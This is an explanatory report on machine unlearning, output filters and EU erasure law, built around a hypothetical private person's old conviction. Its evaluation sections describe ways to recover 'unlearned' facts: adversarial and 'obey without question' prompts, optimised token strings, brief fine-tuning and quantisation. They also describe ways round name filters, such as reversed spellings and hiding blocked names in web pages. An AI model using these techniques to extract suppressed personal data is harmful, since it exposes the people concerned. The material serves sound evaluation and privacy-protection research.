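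Gupta and colleagues did not subtract correct guesses from their attack results. They used a reference model to calculate forget quality but did not report the attack's recovery rate on that model, so we can't tell how much of the 72.8% to 84.3% recovery came from guessing. If the reference model's rate were 24%, about 77% of the learned knowledge would have survived NPO and 95% would have survived RMU. If it were 60%, the figures would be 47% and 88%.

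Some replies were certainly not guesses. One model named the literary prize an author had won, and another reproduced word for word a 27-word sentence about the influence of an author's parents. The attacks therefore recovered real knowledge from models that had passed the standard test, but the study can't show how much.

The correction for guessing would differ for each fact about Vos. A model can often guess his sex or nationality from his name, but if asked what happened to Henrik Vos in 2009, it is very unlikely to guess a suspended sentence for insurance fraud. If asked whether he has a criminal record, yes or no, it may well guess right half the time.

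### Wrong answers that hide the right one

The form of the question also affects what a test can detect. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that hide a fact among false ones, using real people with Wikipedia pages as test cases. One treated model stated that Benedetto Varchi, a sixteenth-century Italian scholar, was born in New York City. A test that only checks for the true birthplace would count this as forgetting.

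But the model may still hold the original fact and reveal it when a question rules out the false alternatives. Sun and colleagues therefore added yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and found that models treated this way often still revealed the fact. Gupta and colleagues, however, found that multiple choice was the least successful of their eight approaches to recovering the information, at 45% to 70%, so a developer shouldn't rely on any single format.

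False answers can also harm a real person. If the treated model's output stated that Vos had been convicted of assault, the model would pass a test that checks for mentions of insurance fraud, but Vos would be worse off.

### Retraining the model briefly

Researchers can also test the weights more directly by training the treated model a little further. If a fact is gone, a few examples about other things shouldn't bring it back. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu et al., 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the unlearning method RMU cut a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Further training on just five examples from the retain set raised accuracy back to 62.4%.

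Retraining a model to check whether it has forgotten something can also teach it the answers. *RepSelect* (2026) tests whether a model has unlearned facts about ten famous people by retraining it, after unlearning, on 400 of the 801 passages in the forget set. Some of the facts that reappear may come from those 400 passages and not from anything left in the weights.

Retraining only on other people's data doesn't fully solve this. Feng and colleagues took a small model released before TOFU existed and fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. The model also got better at questions about authors it had never seen. The authors are unrelated, so it must have picked up patterns in how GPT-4 invents people and writes questions. Maini and colleagues had varied the biographies to reduce such patterns after noticing that most of the authors in an early draft were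 born between 1970 and 1980, but some patterns evidently remained.

The best safeguard is to fine-tune the reference model in the same way, as the PrivUn experiment on company emails did. Even the reference model revealed some records after brief fine-tuning, so the test itself accounted for part of the recovery. But the model treated with gradient ascent revealed about four times as many.

Prompts can also supply answers. Some attacks use a computer search to find a string of tokens that makes a model answer correctly after unlearning. Feng and colleagues calculated that a 100-token string can carry about 1,500 bits of information, and that about 1,430 bits would be enough to encode all the answers one such attack got right. They then optimised a string on a model they had deliberately overfitted to the test questions. Putting that string before the same questions raised the original model's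 accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, although that model had not undergone any unlearning.

Scores also depended on how the researchers read the answer. With one attack string, a treated model scored 53.9% when they looked at which answer letter it ranked highest and 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Feng and colleagues conclude that current evaluations can overstate or understate forgetting. They recommend limiting how much information a test adds and reporting results for several question formats.

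This criticism applies less to prompts in ordinary language. A request to answer "for academic research" contains no information about where an author was born, but a multiple-choice question contains the answer, and so does a prompt that quotes half the biography.

### Compressing the weights

Compressing a model can test whether it has forgotten without supplying the answers, because compression adds no information about anyone. Developers often store each weight with fewer bits, a step called quantisation, to make a model cheaper to run. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that a model treated with a form of gradient ascent kept only 13% of its original knowledge of a collection of books. After quantisation, that figure rose to about 89%.

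*QUAIL* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method designed to survive quantisation, explains the recovery. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. Suppose the weights range from −1 to 1 and each is stored in 4 bits. That allows 16 steps, each 0.125 wide. If unlearning moved a weight by 0.001, its chance of crossing into the next step is about 0.001 / 0.125, or 0.8%. Nearly all the weights therefore round to the same values as before unlearning, and the quantised model behaves much like a quantised copy of the original model.

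Unlearning methods are vulnerable to this partly because they are designed to change the weights as little as possible, to protect the model's other knowledge. Tests on the full-precision model therefore aren't enough for Vos if the public uses a compressed one. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can compress them too.

### Famous people as a test of repeated facts

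All of TOFU's facts enter the model during fine-tuning, whereas *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses facts that models had already learned in their main training run. It covers 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, such as Stephen King, with 13,131 test questions: 3,268 sentences with a gap to fill, 2,879 ordinary questions and 6,984 adversarial ones. *RWKU* is the closest test to the case of someone whose data is heavily duplicated, because many web pages repeat the same facts about a celebrity.

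RWKU doesn't provide a forget set, because a fact may come from many training documents and Jin and colleagues consider it very hard to find them all. Instead, they had the model generate text about each person and used that as the forget set. With gradient ascent, this worked about as well as using the person's Wikipedia page and did less damage to related knowledge. Vos's developer could try the same method to avoid searching for copies, but the generated text might leave out some of the memorised personal data and include facts about the dentist.

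The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights when the researchers removed one person at a time. The scores, out of 100, measure overlap with the correct answer. Lower scores are better in the first three columns, and higher scores are better in the last.

| Method | Gaps filled | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions | Related facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
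| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |

Refusal training did best on both kinds of question, but the model could still fill in most of the gaps, much as Krishnan and colleagues' models could still complete biographies. NPO was the most consistent of the three methods, though much of the knowledge remained and the score for related facts fell by 18 points. When 10 to 50 people were targeted at once, scores for both the targets and their neighbours stayed largely unchanged under NPO, while gradient ascent began to ruin the model at 30 people.

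*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a separate audit, found even less forgetting. On RWKU, Llama 3 scored 0.794 before unlearning and between 0.754 and 0.868 after attempts to remove facts about ten people with four methods. On TOFU, unlearning lowered the score from about 0.73 to between 0.13 and 0.53. The two tests used different models and training texts, so the source of the facts may explain only part of this contrast. Some RWKU scores rose after unlearning, which suggests that word overlap is a noisy measure.

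In the same audit, adding an instruction to obey the user without question undid the apparent partial success of refusal training on 30 famous people. The training had lowered the score to 0.456, but with the instruction it rose to 0.805, slightly above where it had started.

RWKU has a serious gap of its own because it lacks a reference model. Nobody is going to retrain Llama 3 without the text about Stephen King, so the scores can't be corrected for guessing. Jin and colleagues also didn't count how many training documents mention each person. A global celebrity probably appears in far more than 2,000 documents and has many more links to other facts than Vos does, so Vos's conviction may be easier to remove than anything in RWKU.

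### Why success on new facts says little about repeated ones

Maini and colleagues designed TOFU to resemble the case of a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. They expected people to exercise the right to be forgotten only over documents rare in the training data, and considered removing public figures less important. Vos fits neither group, because he is a private person whose story is in 2,000 documents.

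Vos's case is harder than TOFU's. A TOFU model learns each answer in one wording, over five passes through a small dataset, shortly before unlearning begins. The researchers have every text that taught it the fact, so the forget set is complete. Vos's conviction appeared in many wordings throughout a long training run, and the developer's search missed 212 of the documents. Experiments by Krishnan and colleagues, among others, suggest that the conviction is harder to unlearn both because it was repeated and because the model learned it in the main training run.

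*Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests two models on RWKU as their developers released them, arguing that teaching them the facts by fine-tuning first would defeat the purpose. Gupta and colleagues caution that real requests may involve more redundant information than TOFU does.

Failure on TOFU is therefore more informative than success. A method that can't remove a fact the model learned recently from one known text is unlikely to remove Vos's conviction, but a method that succeeds on TOFU may still fail on a fact with 2,000 copies.

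Researchers could answer that question with an experiment. They would invent people, insert data about them into a main training run at different numbers of copies, leave some people out to measure how often the model guesses correctly, and then try to make the model unlearn the rest. The Hubble models, which were trained with inserted biographies, would be a natural place to start, although their highest count, 256 copies, is far below 2,000.

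## Can the system be stopped from saying what the model still knows?

A developer that can't remove Vos's conviction from the model's weights can still try to keep it out of the chatbot's answers. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model or find the 2,000 documents, but it has to recognise the conviction whenever it is about to appear in an answer, however the user phrases the question.

### Where a developer can intervene

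The bluntest tool is a name block, which is software that compares the user's question, the model's answer or both with a list of names and ends the conversation if it finds a match. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, distinguish simple filters that look for an exact full name from more sophisticated ones that also catch other references to the person. They expect both kinds to miss some material they should block and to block some they shouldn't.

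A classifier is a second model that checks whether the question or the draft answer would reveal personal details. Phone numbers and email addresses are fairly easy to detect because of their format. But convictions appear in ordinary sentences, and a classifier that blocked every mention of one would also block accurate answers about corrupt politicians. To protect Vos, the classifier needs information about who he is and what he wants kept private.

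The developer can also instruct the model to decline, using the system prompt, a text that the system adds to every conversation. Binns and Edwards mention a proposal to list in this prompt the people who have made erasure requests, but they doubt that it would be foolproof. The list could also become very long. By their figures, Google processed about three million right-to-be-forgotten requests in the first five years. Three million names would come to roughly ten million tokens, which the model would have to process before every answer.

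Instructions can fail even when they are short. Kim and colleagues told Zephyr-7B, a small model from 2023, to avoid certain subjects. Its accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 62% to 53%, but its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly more, from 55% to 44%. Newer models follow instructions much better, so they would probably do less badly.

Some developers train refusals into the model as well. OpenAI's *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* gives addresses and contact information as examples of what its models are trained to withhold, and another OpenAI document extends this to some data already public. This training applies to kinds of information, not particular people, so it may not cover a conviction reported in a newspaper.

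If the chatbot searches the web, the developer also has to exclude Vos from retrieval. The developer can remove specific URLs from the results, remove any page that mentions both Vos and the conviction, or block searches for his name. Excluding him from retrieval works only alongside one of the other tools, because the model can still answer from its weights.

### Copies, phrasings and namesakes

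A filter needs only one rule for Vos whether the training data contained one document about his conviction or 2,000, which is its main advantage over deletion and unlearning. The exception is retrieval exclusion by page address, where the developer needs a separate entry for every page still online and another each time a site reposts the story. Repetition also affects other filters indirectly, because a model that has learned a fact well will produce it in response to more kinds of question, leaving more for the filter to catch.

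A filter's work grows with the number of ways to ask a question. Binns and Edwards compare a chatbot with a database, where someone could in principle test every query that returns a person's record. A chatbot accepts any text, a small change in wording can change the answer, and its own wording is partly random, so nobody can check every question that might lead to the conviction. The filter would have to recognise "H. Vos", "Vos, Henrik", misspellings, the name in other alphabets, and descriptions that don't name him, such as "the rowing club treasurer with the suspended sentence".

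Kim and colleagues tested how well filters cope with such indirect questions, using the invented authors from TOFU. One filter, ECO, scrambles any question that its classifier flags as concerning a protected person. It reduced leaks from indirect questions by only 11.2%.

Their own method, CURE, checks the answer instead:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A search finds the entries on an exclusion list whose wording is closest to the question and the draft.
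3. A small add-on to the model reads those entries and judges whether the draft reveals any of them.
4. If it does, the add-on rewrites the draft. Otherwise the user gets the draft unchanged.

CURE reduced leaks on the same questions by 69.2%. After the same correction for lucky guesses as before, about 10% of the learned knowledge still came out through CURE, compared with about 85% through ECO. CURE made answering 32% slower on average. Each new request only requires adding an entry to the list, and CURE's performance held steady over 20 successive requests, whereas the unlearning method NPO ruined the model after a few.

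Vos probably couldn't expect results this good, because the add-on had been trained on other authors from the same dataset and all the facts to be protected were written out in advance. The rewriting can also produce false answers. In one of the paper's examples, it changes an author's father from a civil engineer to a chef. Vos's filter should leave the subject out without substituting anything.

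Filtering is also harder when many people share the name. In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a year that mention a Henrik Vos, and 100 of them reveal the conviction. The rest are about the dentist, other namesakes, or Vos's boats. A more selective filter, which looks for the name together with the conviction, catches 95% of the revealing answers and wrongly stops 1% of the others.

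| Filter | Revealing answers stopped (of 100) | Other answers stopped (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Name block | 100 | 9,900 |
| Name and conviction | 95 | 99 |

The name block stops every answer that names Vos, but it also makes the dentist impossible to find. The selective filter is far better for the dentist, but it still stops about as many harmless answers as harmful ones because harmless answers are much more common. Neither catches an answer that identifies Vos without naming him.

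### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, when users asked ChatGPT "Who is David Mayer?", it began an answer, deleted the text and showed an error message, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

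404 Media found that typing one of these names anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also triggered the error. Since the name wasn't in that prompt, the software was probably checking the model's output, and the model could still write the name.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" by mistake, and it fixed the error. When Entrepreneur tried the name again, ChatGPT replied that it was common and asked which David Mayer the user meant. The other five names still produced errors.

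The reasons for blocking those five names are partly guesswork. ChatGPT had falsely accused Hood, an Australian mayor, of bribery and Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to have his data deleted, and Techdirt infers that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. Zittrain, a Harvard professor, hadn't asked for anything, and nobody seemed to know why Faber was on the list. Benj Edwards, who had covered the story for Ars Technica, disputed Techdirt's claim that the cause was unknown. He commented that the names were in a hard-coded filter, begun in April 2023 to stop ChatGPT from making up claims about people.

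Binns and Edwards describe a case more clearly linked to an erasure request. In 2023, Alexander Hanff asked OpenAI to erase his data after users got answers from ChatGPT stating that he was dead. By his account, OpenAI put a filter on his name. He considered this inadequate and demanded that the company delete its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. OpenAI does not seem to have done so.

The episode also showed that a crude block can affect people it wasn't meant for. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a user who changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer and found that the chatbot wouldn't acknowledge it. Binns told The Wall Street Journal that developers need a way to distinguish people who share a name. Entrepreneur also reports Ars Technica's suggestion that blocked names give attackers a new way to interfere with the chatbot. For instance, someone could hide a blocked name in a web page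 to stop ChatGPT from reading it.

A visible error also attracts attention. People who saw the David Mayer message speculated about a member of the Rothschild family, and about a historian whom official agencies had confused with a terrorist. If ChatGPT broke off whenever someone typed "Henrik Vos", a curious user might well search the web and find the newspaper's story. An answer that describes his boats and leaves out the conviction would serve Vos better.

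### What developers offer people who ask

Anyone can use an OpenAI form to ask that information about them stop appearing in ChatGPT's responses if it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate, according to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. They don't need an account, but they do need proof of identity, detailed reasons and links to chats in which the information appears. So Vos would first have to get ChatGPT to reveal his conviction, which could take several attempts because the same question can produce different answers.

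The company then weighs his privacy against other interests, such as freedom of expression. Several factors on its list favour Vos. He is a private individual, the conviction is seventeen years old, and it could still harm his prospects. But the information is accurate, and OpenAI also considers whether the public still has an interest in a conviction. He has a good case, but the outcome isn't certain.

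On this page, OpenAI promises only that the information won't appear in responses. It makes no promise about the training data or the weights, and it doesn't explain how it carries out removals. In an earlier dispute over false information about a public figure, the company refused a request to correct or delete the information. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the data without affecting its ability to filter out everything about that person. The current form asks for the specific details and page addresses concerned, which suggests that OpenAI can now be more selective.

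OpenAI itself cites repetition when explaining why people need such a form. Its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that ChatGPT's answers may include personal information about people who appear "multiple times on the public internet". OpenAI gives public figures as the example, but Vos also fits the description.

Google's privacy notice for its Gemini chatbot, updated in August 2026, covers objections to the processing of personal data and requests to correct inaccurate data in responses. The April 2024 version links both to laws such as the GDPR and lets people file a request through the Help Center or by reporting a response in the app. Vos would have to object rather than ask for a correction, because the information about his conviction is accurate.

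Meta offers him less. *How to stop Facebook from training its AI on your data*, from Tom's Guide, describes an earlier version of Meta's form that let people ask for the deletion of third-party information used to train its models, or raise a concern about a response from its AI. Redact, a company that sells privacy software, describes a later version with a single checkbox and no deletion option. On that form, Meta says it doesn't store third-party information in a way that lets it identify whose it is.

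Vos can still object, because Meta accepts objections to processing that it bases on legitimate interests, which is probably its basis for training on web pages. Its explanation on the form is also a poor reason for refusing to filter answers, because a filter needs only the name and description that he supplies and doesn't require Meta to find him in its dataset.

### Models that people download

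These removals work, if at all, only on a service the company runs itself. An output filter is separate software, so anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the model without the filter.

The Swiss developers of Apertus plan to handle deletion requests with an output filter. *Apertus* (2026) presents the models as fully open and designed with data compliance in mind. The models' use policy, quoted in a forum discussion also titled *Apertus*, says that the developer, SNAI, will regularly publish a file of hash values that users can apply as a filter. The file will reflect the deletion requests SNAI has received, and the policy strongly advises users to download it every six months.

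A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can simply run the calculation backwards to recover the text. The user's software would compute codes for parts of each answer and remove any part whose code is in the file. This partly answers the objection that a blocklist is itself a store of personal data, because names don't appear in the file.

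Even if the file contains hashes of names, anyone can compute the hash for "Henrik Vos" and check whether he is on the list. They can also compare two editions to see which hashes are new. Any change in the text changes the hash, so "H. Vos" would need its own entry. The dentist who shares his name would match the entry meant for someone else.

It is unclear whether SNAI has delivered the file. In its summary of the training data for Apertus 1.5, Swiss AI (2026) gives an email address for requests and says it filters personal identifying information from the data "when applicable". Even if the file exists, it protects Vos only where users choose to apply it.

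Many of those users won't run the original model anyway. Graßhoff and colleagues use the term "models in the dark" for models derived from an earlier one with too little transparency for anyone to trace them. One company might adapt a downloaded model for customer service, and another might turn that version into a tool for screening job applicants. Each adapted model can retain the information about Vos's conviction. He would have no way of knowing that the screening tool descends from a model trained on his data, and the original developer may not know that the tool exists.

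How far a developer can correct a model after release depends on how it released the model. If it only offers the model as a service, it can change its own copy. If it gave the weights to known customers, it can contact them and send a new version, although the files are many gigabytes in size. If it published the weights, reaching everyone who has a copy is nearly impossible; people have downloaded Meta's Llama models, for example, more than a billion times.

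Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like the one in ordinary software. But nobody could easily force users to install the updates, and updating the original model wouldn't necessarily remove the data from models already derived from it. Distributing a corrected model can also expose the removed data, and the paper cites attacks that recovered unlearned data by comparing a model before and after the removal.

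### How much of the harm a filter prevents

Filters erase nothing, and people have repeatedly found ways round them. For these reasons, Graßhoff and colleagues follow the French data protection authority in seeing little role for filters except as an emergency measure when everything else is disproportionate. Binns and Edwards also call such measures brittle.

But another argument from Binns and Edwards favours filters. Someone whose reputation a chatbot has damaged, they argue, will usually care less about compensation than about keeping the claim out of answers to strangers. Vos likewise worries about a landlord, an employer or a new neighbour typing his name into a popular chatbot. A selective filter on the few most widely used services, combined with retrieval exclusion, could stop most of those people from learning about the conviction this way.

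A determined investigator could download an open model and question it for hours, but an ordinary search would find the newspaper's story much faster. While the story stays online, leaks past the filter add little to what such a person can already find. Accidental disclosure is a more serious problem, for instance when someone asks about the rowing club's history and the chatbot mentions its treasurer. A filter that checks answers has a reasonable chance of catching this, but one that only checks the question for his name has none.

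This argument gets weaker if the newspaper takes its story down. The weights might then be one of the few places a stranger could still come across the conviction, so a filter failure would do more damage. Vos would also depend on the company to keep his entry on the list and apply the list to every new model and product. Binns and Edwards recommend filters as a backstop, alongside removing data before training and unlearning in batches.

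## What do European data protection authorities ask of developers?

Whether an output filter is enough to answer Vos's request depends partly on whether the law treats the model's weights as containing his personal data. If it does, the right to erasure applies to the model as well as to the training dataset. If not, the developer can leave the model unchanged and deal only with the dataset and the chatbot's answers. European authorities have disagreed on this question.

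### Do weights contain personal data?

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper concluding that large language models store no personal data. On this view, the weights record statistical relationships between pieces of words, none of which is information about a particular person. Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University, discusses the paper in a series for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and attributes the same position to the Danish authority. Under this position, people have no rights over the model itself, and unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful to use the model in a chatbot later. Vos would still have rights over the training data and over answers about him.

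The EDPB rejected any general rule in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. Authorities have to look at each model, because even one that nobody designed to provide information about people may have some of it "absorbed" in its parameters, a phrase that Graßhoff and colleagues quote from the Opinion. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

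- someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
- a user obtains such data by asking questions, whether or not they meant to.

The assessment has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

Repetition makes both of these more likely, so widely copied facts are the most likely to make a model fail the test. The test also covers everyone in the training data, so a model that no longer held any data about Vos could still fail because of what it retained about other people.

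Hamburg's view is hardest to defend for text that appeared many times in a model's training data and that the model can continue word for word, as the models Carlini and colleagues tested often could. A defender could reply that a model can produce a true statement without having stored it, as when it guesses someone's nationality from their surname, but that doesn't explain how a model could produce a stranger's phone number or the details of Vos's sentence.

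The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) take an approach that Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, calls recipient-specific. The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. If authorities apply this to model weights, the same file might be personal data for a developer that also holds the newspaper's story, but anonymous for a company that uses the model only to sort invoices. Vos's rights would then cover some copies of the model but not others.

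### Rights over the training dataset

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, follows the Opinion and gives developers practical instructions. According to its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), people have rights over the training dataset, and also over the model unless it is anonymous. Large language models trained on public sources generally aren't anonymous, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures.

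A developer should tell the person whether it took the request to be about the dataset or the model, and what it has done about each. This matters most when it has changed the dataset but not the model. For example, if the developer had deleted 1,788 documents but left the chatbot as it was, "We have erased your data" would be a poor reply to Vos.

For the dataset, the CNIL accepts that a developer often can't tell whose data it holds, and that it doesn't have to keep identifying details just to answer requests. The person making the request can supply more information, such as a username or a photograph. In one of the guidance's examples, a scraped text dataset is so large that searching it by keyword is very difficult. The developer could ask the person for the addresses of the web pages concerned and keep an index of addresses to find them. The CNIL presents the index as only one option,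 and the GDPR doesn't require the developer to record every address.

An index of addresses works well for a single page but badly for a widely copied story. Suppose Vos knows of 20 pages, and the crawl captured each of them five times. Because repeated snapshots share an address, the developer would find all 100 documents, but that is only 5% of the total. The developer could then use those 100 to search for near-copies and retellings, but the guidance doesn't ask for this or mention duplicates.

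Vos might do better to start with an access request. The CNIL notes that the right of access includes extracts from the training data where a person needs them to exercise other rights. The extracts would show him which documents the developer had found, and he could point out any it had missed. The developer would have to protect other people's rights when sharing the extracts, for instance by hiding the names of the nine other defendants in the court round-up.

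Developers must tell recipients of the dataset about an erasure. To help them do this, the CNIL suggests logging downloads and using licences that oblige recipients to apply erasures too. But a list of 1,788 deleted documents helps a recipient find only those documents. A recipient that has merged the dataset with its own crawls probably has other copies of the story and needs to run its own search.

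The CNIL's separate summary, *AI system development* (2026), lists safeguards that can help a developer justify training on the basis of legitimate interests. One is a "discretionary" right to erasure from training datasets, which people could use without giving reasons. If the developer offered it, Vos wouldn't have to argue from his particular situation. Another is a right to object before collection begins, with enough time before training for people to use it. A third is reducing the risk of memorisation. Deduplication is an obvious way to do this, though the evidence suggests that it is less effective for heavily copied facts.

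### Finding a person in the model

Requests about the model itself are harder to handle, because the developer first has to establish whether the model holds anything about Vos. The CNIL considers that, in most cases, developers cannot currently identify everything a model has memorised about someone without that person's help. A developer that still has the training data can search it for the person first, then check whether the model outputs the information. The guidance recommends that developers of generative AI set up an internal procedure for this, for example using a list of carefully chosen prompts.

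People can also supply prompts themselves. The CNIL suggests asking the model to complete part of an online article, which in Vos's case would be the newspaper's story. Judging by the Hubble results, this would work much better than asking about him by name. Someone whose data appears in only one document would probably not get the model to reproduce it. The thousands of copies help Vos here because they make the memorisation easier to demonstrate.

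A correct answer isn't always proof of memorisation. The guidance warns that the model may have generated it from patterns in other data, or that the system may have found it by searching the web. The developer should therefore repeat the test with retrieval switched off, and preferably with an invented person in Vos's place. If the model's output also attributes insurance fraud to the invented person, its answer about Vos is very weak evidence of memorisation.

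When the tests find nothing but can't rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends telling the person that the model may still have retained their data. A developer that still holds the dataset should confirm that it used the data for training. Flatly denying that the model retained the data would be hard to justify for a story with 2,000 copies.

Graßhoff and colleagues see a loophole in this part of the guidance, because a developer could declare that it can't identify anyone in its model and refuse every request under Article 11. They also see a difficulty for developers, since testing a model for one person's data may expose someone else's. The loophole should be narrower in Vos's case, because a developer can hardly claim it can't find him in the model after he has sent the developer a prompt that makes the model output his conviction.

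### When retraining costs too much

Once the developer has found the data, the CNIL applies a proportionality test, weighing the sensitivity of the data and the harm its disclosure could do against the developer's freedom to conduct its business. The effect on that freedom depends on how feasible the remedy is, how much money, staff and computing it requires, and its environmental impact.

Two examples show how the CNIL would apply the test. In the first, a large language model correctly tells users the official roles of certain public figures, and one of those figures asks for erasure. Because retraining would be very expensive, the developer may in principle refuse. In the second, an insurance company's model reveals details of a real person's claim settlement. The developer must in principle propose a solution, even though the person never objected to being in the training data.

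Graßhoff and colleagues quote only the end of the first example, about the cost and the refusal, which makes the rule look broader than it is. The example involves a public figure and information about a public role. Vos's information is also accurate, and retraining would cost the developer just as much, but he is a private person and the information is a seventeen-year-old conviction. In those respects he is closer to the insurance claimant. A developer that cited the first example to refuse him outright would be applying it too broadly, though "propose a solution" doesn't necessarily mean retraining.

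Repetition strengthens Vos's side of the balance by making the model more likely to reveal the conviction. On the developer's side, it makes the search longer and more expensive but hardly changes the cost of retraining, because retraining without 1,788 documents takes about as much computing as retraining without one. Duplication should therefore strengthen the case for retraining, at least where the developer trains a single model on the whole dataset. A chatbot can bring up the conviction when the user wasn't looking for it, which weakens an argument the developer might make, that a story with so many copies online is no longer private and one more source does little extra harm. The guidance gives no view on either argument.

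The CNIL also warns developers that if unlearning techniques improve, they may have to grant requests they can refuse today. Vos could ask again in a few years, and a sensible developer would keep a record of his request so that it could be reconsidered.

### Periodic retraining, with filters in the meantime

The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy and lets developers handle many requests in one run. The GDPR's deadline of one to three months still applies. If the developer can't retrain by then, it can use filters until the next model is ready. It should then supply the new version to its users and encourage them to delete the old one. If necessary, its contracts should require users to keep the model up to date.

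This fits the way developers already work, but it assumes that they have removed all of the person's data from the dataset, which isn't true for Vos. The guidance describes retraining as a way to erase data "at the heart of the model" once the developer has changed the dataset. If the search missed 212 documents, the new model still trains on them. The developer could find out whether this matters by running the same prompts on the new model that it used on the old one. The CNIL recommends such prompts for establishing what a model has retained.

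The CNIL also says that a developer that can't identify people in its dataset doesn't have to keep the data just to answer requests. If the developer had discarded the data, Vos would have to rely on filters or approximate unlearning. The guidance describes unlearning as a promising field of research but doesn't list it among the two main techniques available today. The test results for heavily repeated facts suggest this caution is justified.

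The CNIL recommends filters where retraining is disproportionate, either temporarily or permanently, provided the developer demonstrates that they are effective and that users can't get round them. This standard is demanding, since even the best filter in Kim and colleagues' tests let some of the knowledge through. In its guidance, the CNIL doesn't specify how many failures are acceptable. A strict reading would rule out every filter discussed so far, while a lenient one would accept a filter that stops ordinary users.

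The CNIL also prefers general rules to a blocklist of people who have made requests. A system could, for example, detect names in its output and replace them wherever it has no reason to provide personal data. General rules avoid the need to keep a list of people who want information about them hidden, and they also protect people who never made a request. Replacing names is more suitable for a tool that summarises contracts than for a general chatbot, which people use to ask about other people. For a chatbot, a workable rule might be to withhold private individuals' criminal convictions, but the system would have to judge who is a private individual. If general rules don't work, the CNIL accepts a blocklist, as long as the developer secures it and checks that unusual gaps in the output don't reveal who is on it.

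Developers who use a filter don't have to search for copies, so they may rely on the "temporary" filter for years without improving that search.

### Can a person insist on full retraining?

Some lawyers think the CNIL concedes too much. Juliussen and colleagues, whom Graßhoff and colleagues quote, argue that full retraining is the only unlearning method with a theoretically proven guarantee. They conclude that a request for retraining has a legal basis in Article 17, and that developers must grant it to comply fully with the GDPR.

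The wording of Article 17 gives the authorities some support, since none of its five exceptions mentions cost. Where the GDPR does allow controllers to plead cost or effort, it does so explicitly, as in the duties to inform other controllers and recipients.

The CNIL answers that erasure in these cases mostly follows from an objection, which already involves weighing the person's interests against the controller's compelling grounds. This is a good answer to Vos's first argument, that the developer's interests don't override his own. It is less convincing against his second, that Article 10 barred the developer from using data about his conviction at all, because the right to erase unlawfully processed data involves no such weighing. If a court agreed that the processing was unlawful, the developer would need another reason for cost to matter, such as the general principle that data protection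 has to be balanced against other fundamental rights.

Neither side addresses duplication, which weakens Juliussen and colleagues' argument in practice. If Vos won an order for full retraining, the developer could fully comply and still release a model trained on the 212 documents that its search missed. An order that set out how thoroughly the developer must search might help him more than one that required only retraining.

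### The case for acting only on outputs

Moerel takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that rights over training data are largely irrelevant. Authorities already tell developers to remove or disguise personal data before training, so a developer that complies should have little left to erase. Deleting what remains doesn't change existing models or guarantee that future ones will give different answers. Keeping records that make people traceable in the dataset also undoes efforts to disguise their data. Moerel proposes that developers block the output instead.

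The CNIL suggests that a person could send in a document for the developer to check against the dataset. Moerel objects that the dataset is unlikely to contain the original file in the same form, although it may well contain the file's content. A developer could truthfully tell Vos that it doesn't have the PDF he sent, while holding 2,000 documents with the same information.

This criticism is at least as good a reason to search the dataset better as to give up on it. Moerel also assumes that little information is available about private people, so a model will rarely get their details right. This is fair for most people, but Vos is a private person who appears in as many documents as a minor celebrity. Imperfect deletion can also help, since in a very large dataset the remaining 212 documents may be too few for a model to retain much. The developer's own filter does not protect Vos when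 other people run the published weights.

Moerel's legal argument relies on *GC and Others*, a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. The court held that the rules on sensitive data apply to a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice means after someone makes a request. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) moved slightly towards this argument in July 2026, when it accepted in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* that the judgment can be relevant when a developer collects special categories of data, such as health data, incidentally. But the draft also requires the developer to take measures to prevent both the collection and the spread of such data, so the Board hasn't accepted that developers can wait and deal only with outputs.

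### What the Board says about deletion and copies

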